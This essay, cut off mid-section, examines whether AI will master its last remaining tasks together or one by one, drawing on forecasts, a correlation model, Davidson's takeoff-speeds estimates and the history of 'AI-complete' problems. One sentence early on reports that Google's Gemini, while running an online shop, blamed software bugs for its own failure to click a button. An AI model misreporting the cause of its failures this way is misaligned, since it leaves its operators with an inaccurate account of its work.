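# Will AI master its last remaining tasks together or one by one? The evidence on correlated task difficulty

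## The dispute over the last tasks AI cannot do

AI systems of the mid-2020s do some work as well as trained experts and fail at other work that most people find easy. GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert that long. The figure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that tests how much work AI systems can do unaided. But on ClockBench, a test of reading the time from pictures of analog clocks, GPT-5 in its "High" setting scores 11.1%, while people score 90.7%, according to the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

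Models have since improved at reading analog clocks but still do worse than people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026, reports that the best model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may do better.

Forecasters disagree about how AI's remaining failures will end. Some expect most of them to disappear within a short period, because they think a few missing abilities cause nearly all of them. Others expect a long series of separate problems, each needing its own data and effort.

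AI models' trouble with reading clocks is consistent with both sides of the dispute. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that models which read a clock correctly almost always got the follow-up arithmetic right too, such as converting the time to another zone, so the difficulty lies in seeing the clock. If weak vision is the general cause, better vision should also fix other failures that Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, collected for a talk in October 2025. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* recounts that the best models of 2024 answered about half the questions on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science problems, but struggled to say whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. Google's Gemini, running an online shop, could not click a "publish" button accurately and blamed software bugs. But Alek Safar, who created ClockBench, also suggests that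 unusual clock faces are rare in training data. In that case, training on more pictures of clocks would improve clock reading without fixing the other failures.

### Terms

METR defines a *task* as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas many hours of debugging are one long task if each repair exposes a new fault. A *gap* is a task or group of tasks that people do adequately and the best AI systems do not. A task's *arrival date* is the date AI first does it as well and as reliably as a competent human worker. *Automation* of a task means that AI does every part of it.

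The definition should include reliability because an AI still fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon. In a METR note (2026), a main contributor to the organization's time-horizon study points out that some work is worth handing to a machine only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time.

*Jaggedness* is unevenness in an AI system's abilities relative to human abilities. The management scholar Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023, and he discusses it in *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing. Because the comparison is with people, a system can be jagged and still match or exceed them at every task. Mollick reports the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability grows, so AI will eventually outperform every person even at the things it is relatively bad at. Coey (2026) adds the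 corollary in *On Jaggedness* that by the time an AI system's worst skill matches the human level, its average skill will be far above it.

### Who expects what

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*, that AI would master its last remaining tasks at nearly the same time. He thought that models already had most of the raw ability they needed and that a few "hobblings" held them back. He picked out three to fix: models started each job knowing nothing about the company, like a new employee in the first five minutes; they could not work on a problem for more than the equivalent of a few minutes; and they could not use a computer as a person does.

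He argued that fixing these problems, perhaps along with a somewhat better underlying model, would produce a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a firm, reads its documents, messages colleagues and completes projects lasting several weeks on its own. He expected such systems by 2027 and thought they could do basically all jobs that people can do remotely. He also expected the economic value of AI to jump rather than rise gradually, because firms must rebuild their procedures to get value from weaker models but could put a drop-in worker straight into an existing job. He allowed that robotics might take longer. For whatever remained, he relied on a second mechanism, in which AI systems take over AI research and remove the last obstacles themselves.

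Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made a similar forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. Douglas called an AI that could serve as a drop-in white-collar worker very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five. He expects the unevenness in AI's abilities to fade as training broadens. He said that models of GPT-2's generation were good mainly at tasks developers had specially tuned them for, but that by GPT-4 a single broadly trained model beat smaller specialized models at their own sub-tasks. He thinks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, is at an early stage of the same shift.

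Bricken's argument does not depend on such generalisation. He would expect companies to automate white-collar work within five years even if progress in algorithms stopped, the models stayed "spiky" and every task had to be fed to them by hand, because the work is so valuable and data on it so easy to collect. Many tasks could then be automated within the same few years with nothing in common except the money spent on them, so a forecast of fast automation does not always imply that the tasks share a cause.

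Their host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed. Patel (2025) estimated in a June essay that if AI progress stopped, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. He grants that the models reason, and describes them breaking problems down and correcting themselves. Yet he still pays a person to tidy his transcripts, because a model does not learn his preferences over months of work. He puts even odds on AI handling a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI learning any white-collar job as a person does by 2032. He expects the models to become far more valuable once they can learn this way. Patel agrees with Aschenbrenner that one missing ability can hold back many tasks, but thinks this one will take longer to develop.

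Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, does not think a single advance will let AI do all the remaining tasks. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated and a roughly 30% chance that it happens within ten. He draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines easily surpass people at things evolution never prepared the brain for, such as long sums, but struggle with things it did. He estimates that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of web research AI agents do. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as automation moves toward the tasks that suit the brain best.

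Erdil also rejects Aschenbrenner's second mechanism. He argues that a researcher's job is as messy as other remote jobs, so AI will not master it much earlier, and that automated researchers would still have to wait for computing power and real-world data. These are reasons to expect the last tasks to be hard for AI. But the 20-year figure comes mostly from the growth of AI revenue and computing capacity, and it would be compatible with AI mastering the last tasks at around the same time.

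Toner explicitly distinguishes how long AI will take to reach the last tasks from how unevenly it will get there. She regards the drop-in remote worker as an "anti-jagged" idea and suspects that unevenness will last, partly because some kinds of work give no clear signal of success to train on. She also says that AI may overtake people at most or all things in the long run and be very disruptive in the short run. She wants forecasters to study the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them.

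Mollick also expects uneven progress, but with sudden jumps. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the one weak component that holds back a whole technical system. AI models could summarise a book for a slide deck long before they could make good slides, and when Google's image generator improved, the slides improved immediately. Mollick says each such jump has so far left new limits where people are still needed. His view is therefore a hybrid in which AI masters tasks in clusters, one cluster after another.

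### Why the last tasks matter

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the date and speed of automation, whether of AI research or of the whole economy, will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. Coey offers a small model that explains why. If a job has *n* steps that must all succeed, and the AI completes step *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, its chance of finishing the job is roughly the product *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ. With 99% success on nine steps and 50% on a tenth, the AI finishes about 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine good steps raises that only to 50%, and all further improvement has to come from the weak one.

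In Mollick's example from medicine, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence) in two days. They estimated that the same work would take people about twelve work-years. The system could not open supplementary files or write to a study's authors for unpublished data. Those limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but the process still needed a human expert because of them.

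In a second version of Coey's model, people can easily assign each step to whichever does it better, a human or AI. Output then depends on the better performer at each step, and a gap in AI's abilities only takes up the human time needed to fill it. The last tasks therefore determine the date of *full* automation, but large economic effects can come well before it. Forecasts differ partly because people have different endpoints in mind. When Patel asked Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu about a drop-in remote worker on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu replied that it depends on whether the worker must do most remote tasks or literally everything, which was what Erdil meant.

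### Three meanings of correlation

In the dispute over whether AI will master its remaining tasks together, "correlation" can refer to three different claims about a pair of tasks, A and B.

**Models that are good at A are also good at B.** This is score correlation, which concerns how models rank. Two tests could put fifty models in exactly the same order even if the best model scored 95% on one and 11% on the other. Rankings also don't always match across tests. On the ClockBench leaderboard, GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for the hardest problems, scores 11.1%, while the ordinary GPT-5 Chat scores 32.8%.

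AI can improve at two kinds of work over the same years and still reach a given level in one well before the other. METR estimated time horizons from existing tests in several fields. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. On those trends, computer use would reach any given level about two years after the other fields.

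Only evidence on whether two tasks, A and B, reach human level at nearly the same date can settle the dispute. Arrival-date correlation is the degree to which an early arrival for A should make us expect an early arrival for B. It comes closer to measuring this than the other two measures, but it still allows for a delay. If computer use always reached human level two years after software, early success in software would be good evidence of early success in computer use, despite the two-year gap.

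METR's comparison cannot show whether such delays will last, because it included hardly any fields with short horizons. METR says it does not know whether those fields will catch up or stagnate. Douglas suggested a cause unrelated to difficulty. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if computer use stayed far behind software engineering, one explanation would be that developers had put all their people and money into software.

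### Cognitive and physical work

Most of the forecasts above concern cognitive work, and usually remote work, which Epoch AI defines as work a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. Epoch AI expects that AI may automate much of this work before physical jobs, because general-purpose robots have improved more slowly. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, has a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

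Douglas attributes the lag in robotics mainly to data, because nobody has recorded human movement on the scale that programmers have recorded their work on the public internet. He thinks robots might lag behind AI's ability to do office work for about a decade. If he is right, many physical tasks would remain beyond AI even if it suddenly mastered all the remaining cognitive ones. Toner points out that many people now use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, so they already expect its abilities to be very jagged.

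The line between the two kinds of work is also unclear. Toner describes a senior scientist who could advise a younger chemist over a video call. The call would count as remote work, but the advice would draw on about forty years of handling equipment. Toner doubts that an AI system without such experience would give good advice.

Even within cognitive work, the measurements cover a narrow range of skills. METR notes that the tests it compared leave out most of the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

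## How far apart the last tasks would fall under different assumptions

A small model shows how the delay between tasks depends on the correlation between their arrival dates, the number of tasks and the forecaster's uncertainty. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions.

Suppose *N* tasks remain, and *Tᵢ* is the arrival date of task *i*:

*Tᵢ* = *m* + *s*(√*ρ* · *Z* + √(1−*ρ*) · *eᵢ*)

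The forecaster expects AI to master each task at date *m*, with a standard deviation of *s*. If *s* = 6 years, the forecaster thinks AI has about a two-in-three chance of mastering any given task within six years of *m*. *Z* is a random draw shared by all the tasks, and it represents anything that would shift every date at once, such as a better training method or a collapse in investment. Each task also has its own draw, *eᵢ*, for obstacles that affect it alone. Both draws come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

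The arrival-date correlation, *ρ*, is a number between 0 and 1. If one task arrives four years early, the forecaster should expect any other task to arrive 4*ρ* years early, which is 3.6 years at *ρ* = 0.9 and two years at *ρ* = 0.5.

*Z* moves all the dates by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the time between them. The expected wait from the average task to the last one is therefore *s*√(1−*ρ*) times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws, which is about 2.5 for 100 tasks. With *s* = 6, the wait is about 10.6 years at *ρ* = 0.5, 4.8 years at *ρ* = 0.9 and 1.5 years at *ρ* = 0.99.

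Because of the square root, the correlation has to be extremely high before the wait becomes short. A one-year wait would require a *ρ* of about 0.996. But AI would master most tasks well before the last one. At *ρ* = 0.9, it would master 90 of the 100 tasks by about 2.4 years after the average date, and the final ten would take roughly another 2.4 years.

The wait depends on *s* as well as the correlation *ρ*. A forecaster with *s* = 2.7 years and *ρ* = 0.5 expects the same 4.8-year wait as one with *s* = 6 years and *ρ* = 0.9. Trenton Bricken's forecast, in which companies quickly automate unrelated tasks one by one, resembles the first case.

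The wait also depends on the number of separate obstacles. If the 100 tasks formed ten clusters of the kind Ethan Mollick expects, and AI mastered every task in a cluster on the same day, the model would have ten draws instead of 100. The wait at *ρ* = 0.9 would then fall from 4.8 years to 2.9.

### If a few tasks are exceptionally hard

A normal distribution makes extreme values very rare, but the difficulty of real tasks may have a heavier tail. For instance, a few tasks might depend on records that nobody has kept, or on a kind of training that nobody has tried.

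If the *eᵢ* are drawn from Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, instead of from a normal distribution, AI masters most tasks closer to the average date but the last few later. The table gives the expected wait in years from the average task to the last, with *s* = 6.

| Arrival-date correlation | 100 tasks, normal | 1,000 tasks, normal | 100 tasks, heavy tail | 1,000 tasks, heavy tail |
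|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 34.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 |

Going from 100 tasks to 1,000 lengthens the wait by less than a third under the normal distribution, but more than doubles the wait under the heavy-tailed one. The last task alone can also delay full automation for a long time. At *ρ* = 0.9 and 100 tasks, it arrives about two and a half years after the second-to-last under the heavy tail, compared with about eight months under the normal distribution. Forecasts of when AI will do every task therefore depend much more on the shape of the tail than forecasts of when it will do most tasks.

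### One ability can have many thresholds

The model so far gives every task the same expected date. But some tasks are harder than others, so AI can master them at different times even if they all depend on a single ability.

Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, often describe the chance of success on a task with a logistic curve:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the capability of the person or AI model, *D* is the difficulty of the task on the same scale, and *a* sets how steeply the chance of success rises with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the chance of success is 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests into one number, uses a curve of this form.

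Suppose that success on every remaining task depends only on *C*, and that the easiest task is 15 points above the best current model and the hardest is 60 points above it. If *C* rises 15 points a year, AI reaches a 50% chance of success on the easiest task after one year and on the hardest after four. It reaches 50% on the other tasks in order of difficulty during the three years in between.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know how fast *C* will rise. The hardest task always takes four times as long as the easiest, so the forecaster could calculate the hardest task's arrival date from the easiest's. The two dates are perfectly correlated but still years apart. If *C* rose twice as fast, the gap would shrink from three years to 18 months and the correlation would stay the same.

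Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If the faster pace is 15 points a year, the earlier pace was about 8, and the same 45-point span would have taken 5.7 years at that rate.

Requiring reliability can separate tasks further. With *a* = 0.2, AI needs about 19 more points to go from 50% success to 98%, which takes about 1.3 years at 15 points a year. With *a* = 0.1, it takes 2.6 years. AI could therefore reach 50% success on two tasks on the same day but become reliable at them more than a year apart.

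Different thresholds also smooth out progress on whole jobs. *The shape of AGI*, an essay on how AI's skills will compare with people's, illustrates this by averaging five S-shaped curves that each rise steeply at a different point. The average rises much more gradually. If a job draws on many abilities, AI could acquire each one fairly suddenly and still improve slowly at the job. Averaging makes sense for jobs in which each part is valuable by itself, but when every step must succeed, as in Coey's model in the previous section, the hardest step matters far more than the average.

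The essay also questions whether a single *C* exists. It notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, beat the median human score on 20 AP exams, which American school pupils take for university credit, but lost at tic-tac-toe and didn't notice. The essay argues that no single number captures general intelligence, or even the intelligence one job requires, so making a model larger will improve some of its skills much more than others. If so, the order in which tasks fall would not be fixed, and the separate draws *eᵢ* in the first model would matter more.

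A single ability can bring all the tasks within reach at about the same time only if their difficulties are close together or *C* jumps. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a drop-in remote worker depends on one of these conditions.

### Davidson's effective-compute gap

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tried to estimate both how far apart the thresholds are and how fast AI would move between them. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. The full version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use AI for that task within a year.

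Davidson measures distance in effective compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. His best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. That gap is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and he considers anything from about one to about eight plausible. In the logistic curve, *C* is the logarithm of effective compute and the gap is the spread in *D*.

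Several of Davidson's reasons support a gap of about this size or larger. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Trends in language models' test scores suggested that some tests would take about four orders of magnitude more training computation to solve than others, and he expects economic tasks to vary more than those tests do. He also considers that AI might learn 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds to process but need examples that take far longer to process for the rest. That alone would make the gap more than five orders of magnitude.

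Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% bigger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates "heroically" from this to 120 points for a brain ten times bigger, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training computation, which would make the gap about two orders of magnitude. He acknowledges that the comparison ignores how much better AI may be at some tasks than others, which is what the dispute over the last tasks is about.

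His other reason for a smaller gap is that it is hard to automate only part of a job. If a firm must reorganise its work before AI can take over a fifth of it, an AI that can readily do that fifth may need to be almost as capable as one that can do the whole job. Aschenbrenner gave a similar reason for expecting the economic value of AI to jump.

#### From distance to years

Davidson estimates that effective compute in the largest training run would take between about five and 12 years to grow by four orders of magnitude, depending on the assumptions. In a simple calculation without any help from AI, it takes about eight years. Effective compute initially grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then slows to about 0.4 once developers can no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. A more detailed model of investment and its bottlenecks raises the estimate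 to about 12 years. When Davidson also assumes that AI automates part of AI research and the wider economy, the estimate falls to about five.

He then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years, with a tenth taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth taking more than 12.5. The date of full automation was much more uncertain, with a 10th percentile of 2029 and an 80th percentile of 2070. In the terms of the first model, most of the uncertainty in Davidson's runs is shared by all tasks. He can therefore be very unsure when AI will automate cognitive work and still expect the automation to finish within a few years of reaching 20%.

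The two quantities are linked, however. When he lowered the median amount of computation needed for full automation by five orders of magnitude, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median wait shortened to 1.7 years. If AI able to do everything is easier to build, the gap below it is less likely to be large, and developers can cross much of it by using more of the world's existing chips in one training run.

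Davidson's own forecast, which allows for what the model leaves out, also has a median of three years, but with a 10% chance of more than 20. He expected practical obstacles, such as gathering data, to slow progress. He also gave about a 6% chance to a sudden jump around the human range of ability, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Such a jump could take AI across even a wide gap very quickly.

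### Objections to Davidson's estimate

An unnamed reviewer argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that some of Davidson's evidence is a poor measure of the gap between the easiest and hardest economic tasks for AI. One example is the amount of computation AI needs to go from beginner to champion at Go. That amount could overstate the gap, because only the best Go players earn a living from the game, or understate it, because other kinds of work may be far harder for AI than Go.

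The reviewer also objects to Davidson averaging his evidence. Differences between language tests, or between human brains, cover only part of the range of economic tasks, so each gives a minimum for the gap. Averaging several minimums produces too low an estimate, so the reviewer would use the largest. At the average pace in Davidson's simple calculation, a gap of five orders of magnitude would take ten years to cross, and one of eight would take 16. The criticism is sound where the minimums are well established, but Davidson's figure for long training examples is less certain because it applies only if the hardest tasks require them.

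Even so, the reviewer thought AI might cross the gap much faster than Davidson expected. A new technique, such as a better way of getting models to reason step by step, could take AI "over the finish line" within a few years. The reviewer doubted that a measure of computing efficiency could capture such an advance.

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, Kannegieter shares that doubt about compute but draws the opposite conclusion. He argued that more computation could not give models of that period reliable abstract reasoning, so progress might pause until researchers found new methods. He also expected shortages of good data to hold AI back, especially in robotics and specialised fields. If he is right, some of the remaining distance cannot be measured in compute. Davidson concedes that his model leaves out data and training environments, and says including them could make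 the transition slower or faster.

Reasoning has not caused a lasting pause in AI progress so far. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration in its index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. That fits Kannegieter's view that AI needed new methods, but it counts against his expectation of long delays while researchers looked for those methods. It doesn't settle whether data shortages will hold back the remaining tasks.

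Davidson estimated the thresholds for 20% and 100% of tasks, and his model fills in the rest with a formula that he did not derive from measurements of individual tasks. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI reaches half of all tasks after about 1.7 orders, and the other half takes the remaining 2.3. His "100%" also means approximately all tasks, so AI could master a few exceptionally hard ones much later without contradicting his forecast.

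### What one would have to measure

The first thing to measure is the spread of difficulty among the tasks AI cannot yet do, but failure on a task reveals very little about how far out of reach it is. On a logistic curve with *a* = 0.2, an AI model has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of success on a task 40 points above its level, and about 1 in 9 million on a task 80 points above it. A hundred attempts at each would almost certainly all fail. Yet if AI improved by 15 points a year, it would reach the second task almost three years after the first. Tests therefore provide the least information about the hardest tasks, which determine when AI will have mastered them all.

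Converting that spread into years requires an estimate of how fast *C* will grow. Past growth is a starting point, but the pace could change if AI speeds up its own development. Davidson estimates that the same distance would take 12 years without that speedup and five years with it.

The shared part of the uncertainty is harder to estimate because AI has only one history. Researchers could compare old forecasts for many tasks with the actual arrival dates. If AI mastered every task three years earlier than forecasters expected, the errors would have a common cause, but one such episode could not establish how large shared errors usually are. Researchers could still use the same data to estimate how widely individual tasks scattered around the common error. That scatter is *s*√(1−*ρ*), the only quantity required to calculate the wait in the first model for a given number of tasks and shape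 of tail. The data would have to include the tasks that AI still cannot do, because omitting them would make the scatter look too small.

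## AI-complete problems and what happened when they were solved

In the 1980s, AI researchers began calling certain problems *AI-complete*, meaning that solving any one of them would amount to creating human-level intelligence. If today's remaining tasks are AI-complete, AI will master them all at about the same time. Researchers have since solved several problems, or at least versions of them, that once seemed to need general intelligence, so we can check what followed.

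### Where the term came from

The LessWrong forum's reference entry *AI-complete* credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 dissertation on programs that daydream, writing that a solution to any one AI problem would solve all the others.

The software of the time made this plausible, because the lack of one ability, common sense, seemed to explain failures in many fields. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, Mallery (1988) described "expert systems", which applied between 300 and 15,000 hand-written rules to a narrow subject. A moderately complex one took about two years to build, and it failed suddenly on cases its programmers had not anticipated. Mallery noted that fairly simple programs could represent expert knowledge, while common sense remained "practically inscrutable".

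In 1993, the *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gave two examples: seeing as well as a human, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. According to the entry, both problems look self-contained, but all attempts to solve them had failed because they seemed to need so much context and intelligence. The entry also used the term more loosely to mean "just too hard".

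Shapiro made the fullest early argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry first published in the early 1990s and later revised. He called several whole research areas AI-complete, including language, vision, learning and robotics. He argued that a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system, because understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge and people have put nearly all human knowledge into words, or could. He also reasoned that the ultimate learning machine could acquire general intelligence by going to school. His case for vision depends on defining the "interpreting" of images "broadly enough".

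By 2012, other researchers had published work applying the label to problems as varied as foreign policy, dreaming, working out which sense of a word a writer intends, and managing changes to biomedical vocabularies.

### What a reduction would have to supply

Montalvo drew an analogy to the *NP-complete* problems of computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length (polynomial time).

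A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a quick procedure *f* that turns every instance *x* of A into an instance *f*(*x*) of B with the same answer. Suppose a program can tell whether any guest list contains ten people who are all strangers to each other. The same program can tell whether a list contains ten people who all know each other if every pair of acquaintances is first relabelled as strangers, and vice versa. The relabelling is quick, and the answer is always right.

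A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that one such problem exists, and Richard Karp added 21 in 1972. Nobody knows a fast method for any of them, but a fast method for one would give a fast method for all the rest.

A reduction from one cognitive task to another, say from proving theorems to translating English into French, would need four things:

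1. **A definition of both tasks**, with a rule for deciding which outputs are acceptable.
2. **An encoder** that turns any theorem into a text to translate, without doing the hard mathematics itself.
3. **A decoder** that turns the French translation into a proof, also without doing the hard part.
4. **A guarantee** that the proof is correct whenever the translation is. If the translator sometimes makes mistakes, the guarantee must also cover how they add up over many translations, as in Coey's model of a job whose steps must all succeed.

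The problems usually called AI-complete have no clear test for whether they have been solved. Shapiro wrote that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so there can be none for programs either.

The encoder is a problem even if one sets definitions aside. A perfect translator, given the question "Is this theorem true?", returns the same question in French. A cleverer encoder could exploit grammar. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the French word for "it" depends on whether "it" means the trophy, which is masculine, or the suitcase, which is feminine. The translation reveals which object the translator thinks is too big. But if the gender of a pronoun depended on whether an unproved theorem is true, a competent human translator would not know the answer and would reword the sentence to avoid the problem, so human-level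 translation requires only the knowledge that human translators use.

#### Yampolskiy's formal definition

In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Yampolskiy tried to define "AI-complete" formally, by analogy with NP-completeness. He imagined a "human oracle" that can compute anything any human mind can. He called a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a polynomial-time procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it.

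Yampolskiy argued that the Turing test meets this definition. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because the interrogator can ask anything, any problem can be posed as a question whose expected answer is the solution. He then reduced the test to answering questions in general, and question answering to understanding speech, using text-to-speech software to read the questions aloud.

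The argument has a gap because passing the test requires the answer an ordinary person would give, which is often wrong or "I don't know". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) repeats Yampolskiy's reduction but also cites Turing's remark that the machine would not try to give the right answers to arithmetic problems. A machine asked to prove a hard theorem can likewise pass by declining. The reduction works if the machine has to match the oracle, which combines the abilities of all human minds, but no individual person could pass that test.

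Yampolskiy's argument about programming has another weakness. He called programming at least as hard as any AI-complete problem because one possible assignment is to write a program that replies to people as an average human would. The argument works only because it counts writing an AI as a programming assignment. A programmer could complete every ordinary assignment, including the tic-tac-toe program Yampolskiy gives as an example, and still be unable to write the AI.

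Other formal work makes more modest claims. According to Yampolskiy, Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who developed the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, defined a hard AI problem in 2003 as one that the AI community agrees is hard and that no current program solves at a stated success rate. Solving one such problem removes it from the category but implies nothing about the others. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) proposed a model of computation that includes a human and classifies problems by how much of the work the human has to do and how much the machine can do. The model could express a partial version of AI-completeness, in which a good translation program reduces the human effort that another task needs without eliminating it.

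### Two claims about a hard problem

A problem can be called AI-complete because solving it *requires* general intelligence or because solving it *provides* general intelligence. The Jargon File defines AI-complete problems as those whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence. Shapiro, by contrast, argues that a machine could start out knowing little and become generally intelligent by learning.

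If a narrow program can solve a problem, the problem doesn't require general intelligence. To show that the solution doesn't provide general intelligence either, we also have to see what people can build from it. If other tasks remain out of reach for years despite serious attempts, the solution did not unlock them. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast that AI will become far more valuable once it can learn on the job is a modern claim that solving one problem will unlock others.

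### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

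IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on specialised chips and scored them using rules that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It could do nothing else, so its win showed that chess did not require general intelligence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but it needed a separately trained network for each game.

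Yampolskiy explains that chess is not AI-complete because a chessboard is too small to encode an arbitrary question. This is reasonable, but he gave the explanation 15 years after Deep Blue's victory. Shapiro did not include chess among his AI-complete areas either, so the fact that solving chess did not lead to solving other tasks counts more against Hofstadter's guess than against Shapiro's list.

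### Translation

In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child who finds his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to know such things, and he dismissed the idea of giving it one as fantasy.

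Machine translation was not solved on any single date. In 2016 Google switched its translation service to neural networks trained on very large collections of paired sentences. In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed parity with human translators on Chinese-to-English news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. The translators had no clear preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences, but preferred the human versions of whole documents.

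The Microsoft system could only translate, so a machine could do much of what people pay translators for without general intelligence. Whether the system met Bar-Hillel's standard is debatable. By 2024, general-purpose language models had overtaken most specialised systems, but the title of that year's report from WMT, the field's main annual competition, still described machine translation as "not solved yet".

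Work on translation did help with other tasks. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on translation, and OpenAI based its first GPT model on it the following year. But OpenAI reused only the design and trained its model from scratch on other text, whereas in an NP-style reduction the translation system itself could have been used to solve the other tasks.

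### Winograd schemas

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test built from sentences like the one about the trophy. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to, and changing one word, such as "big" to "small", reverses the answer. He named the questions after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972. Levesque hoped the test would be a better sign of thinking than Turing's test because it left no room for evasive conversation. He also expected that access to a large body of English text would not help much in answering the questions.

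At the first Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, the best program got about 58% right, short of the 90% needed for the main prize. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues took RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had trained on a large body of English text, and trained it further on tens of thousands of similar questions. The resulting model answered about 90% of a standard set of 273 schemas correctly.

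The same model, however, scored about 79% on Sakaguchi's larger test, WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people. The researchers had removed questions from that test that gave away the answer through word associations. RoBERTa fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation. Levesque's collaborators Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepts that programs had beaten the test but denies that they had acquired human common sense.

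This case is directly relevant to Bar-Hillel's argument, because understanding his sentence about the pen also requires knowing the relative size of two objects. He was right that a good translator needs such knowledge, but wrong to think that people would have to write it down in an encyclopedia for the machine.

### Conversation that passes for human

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot, had passed the Turing test because it fooled a third of the judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge.

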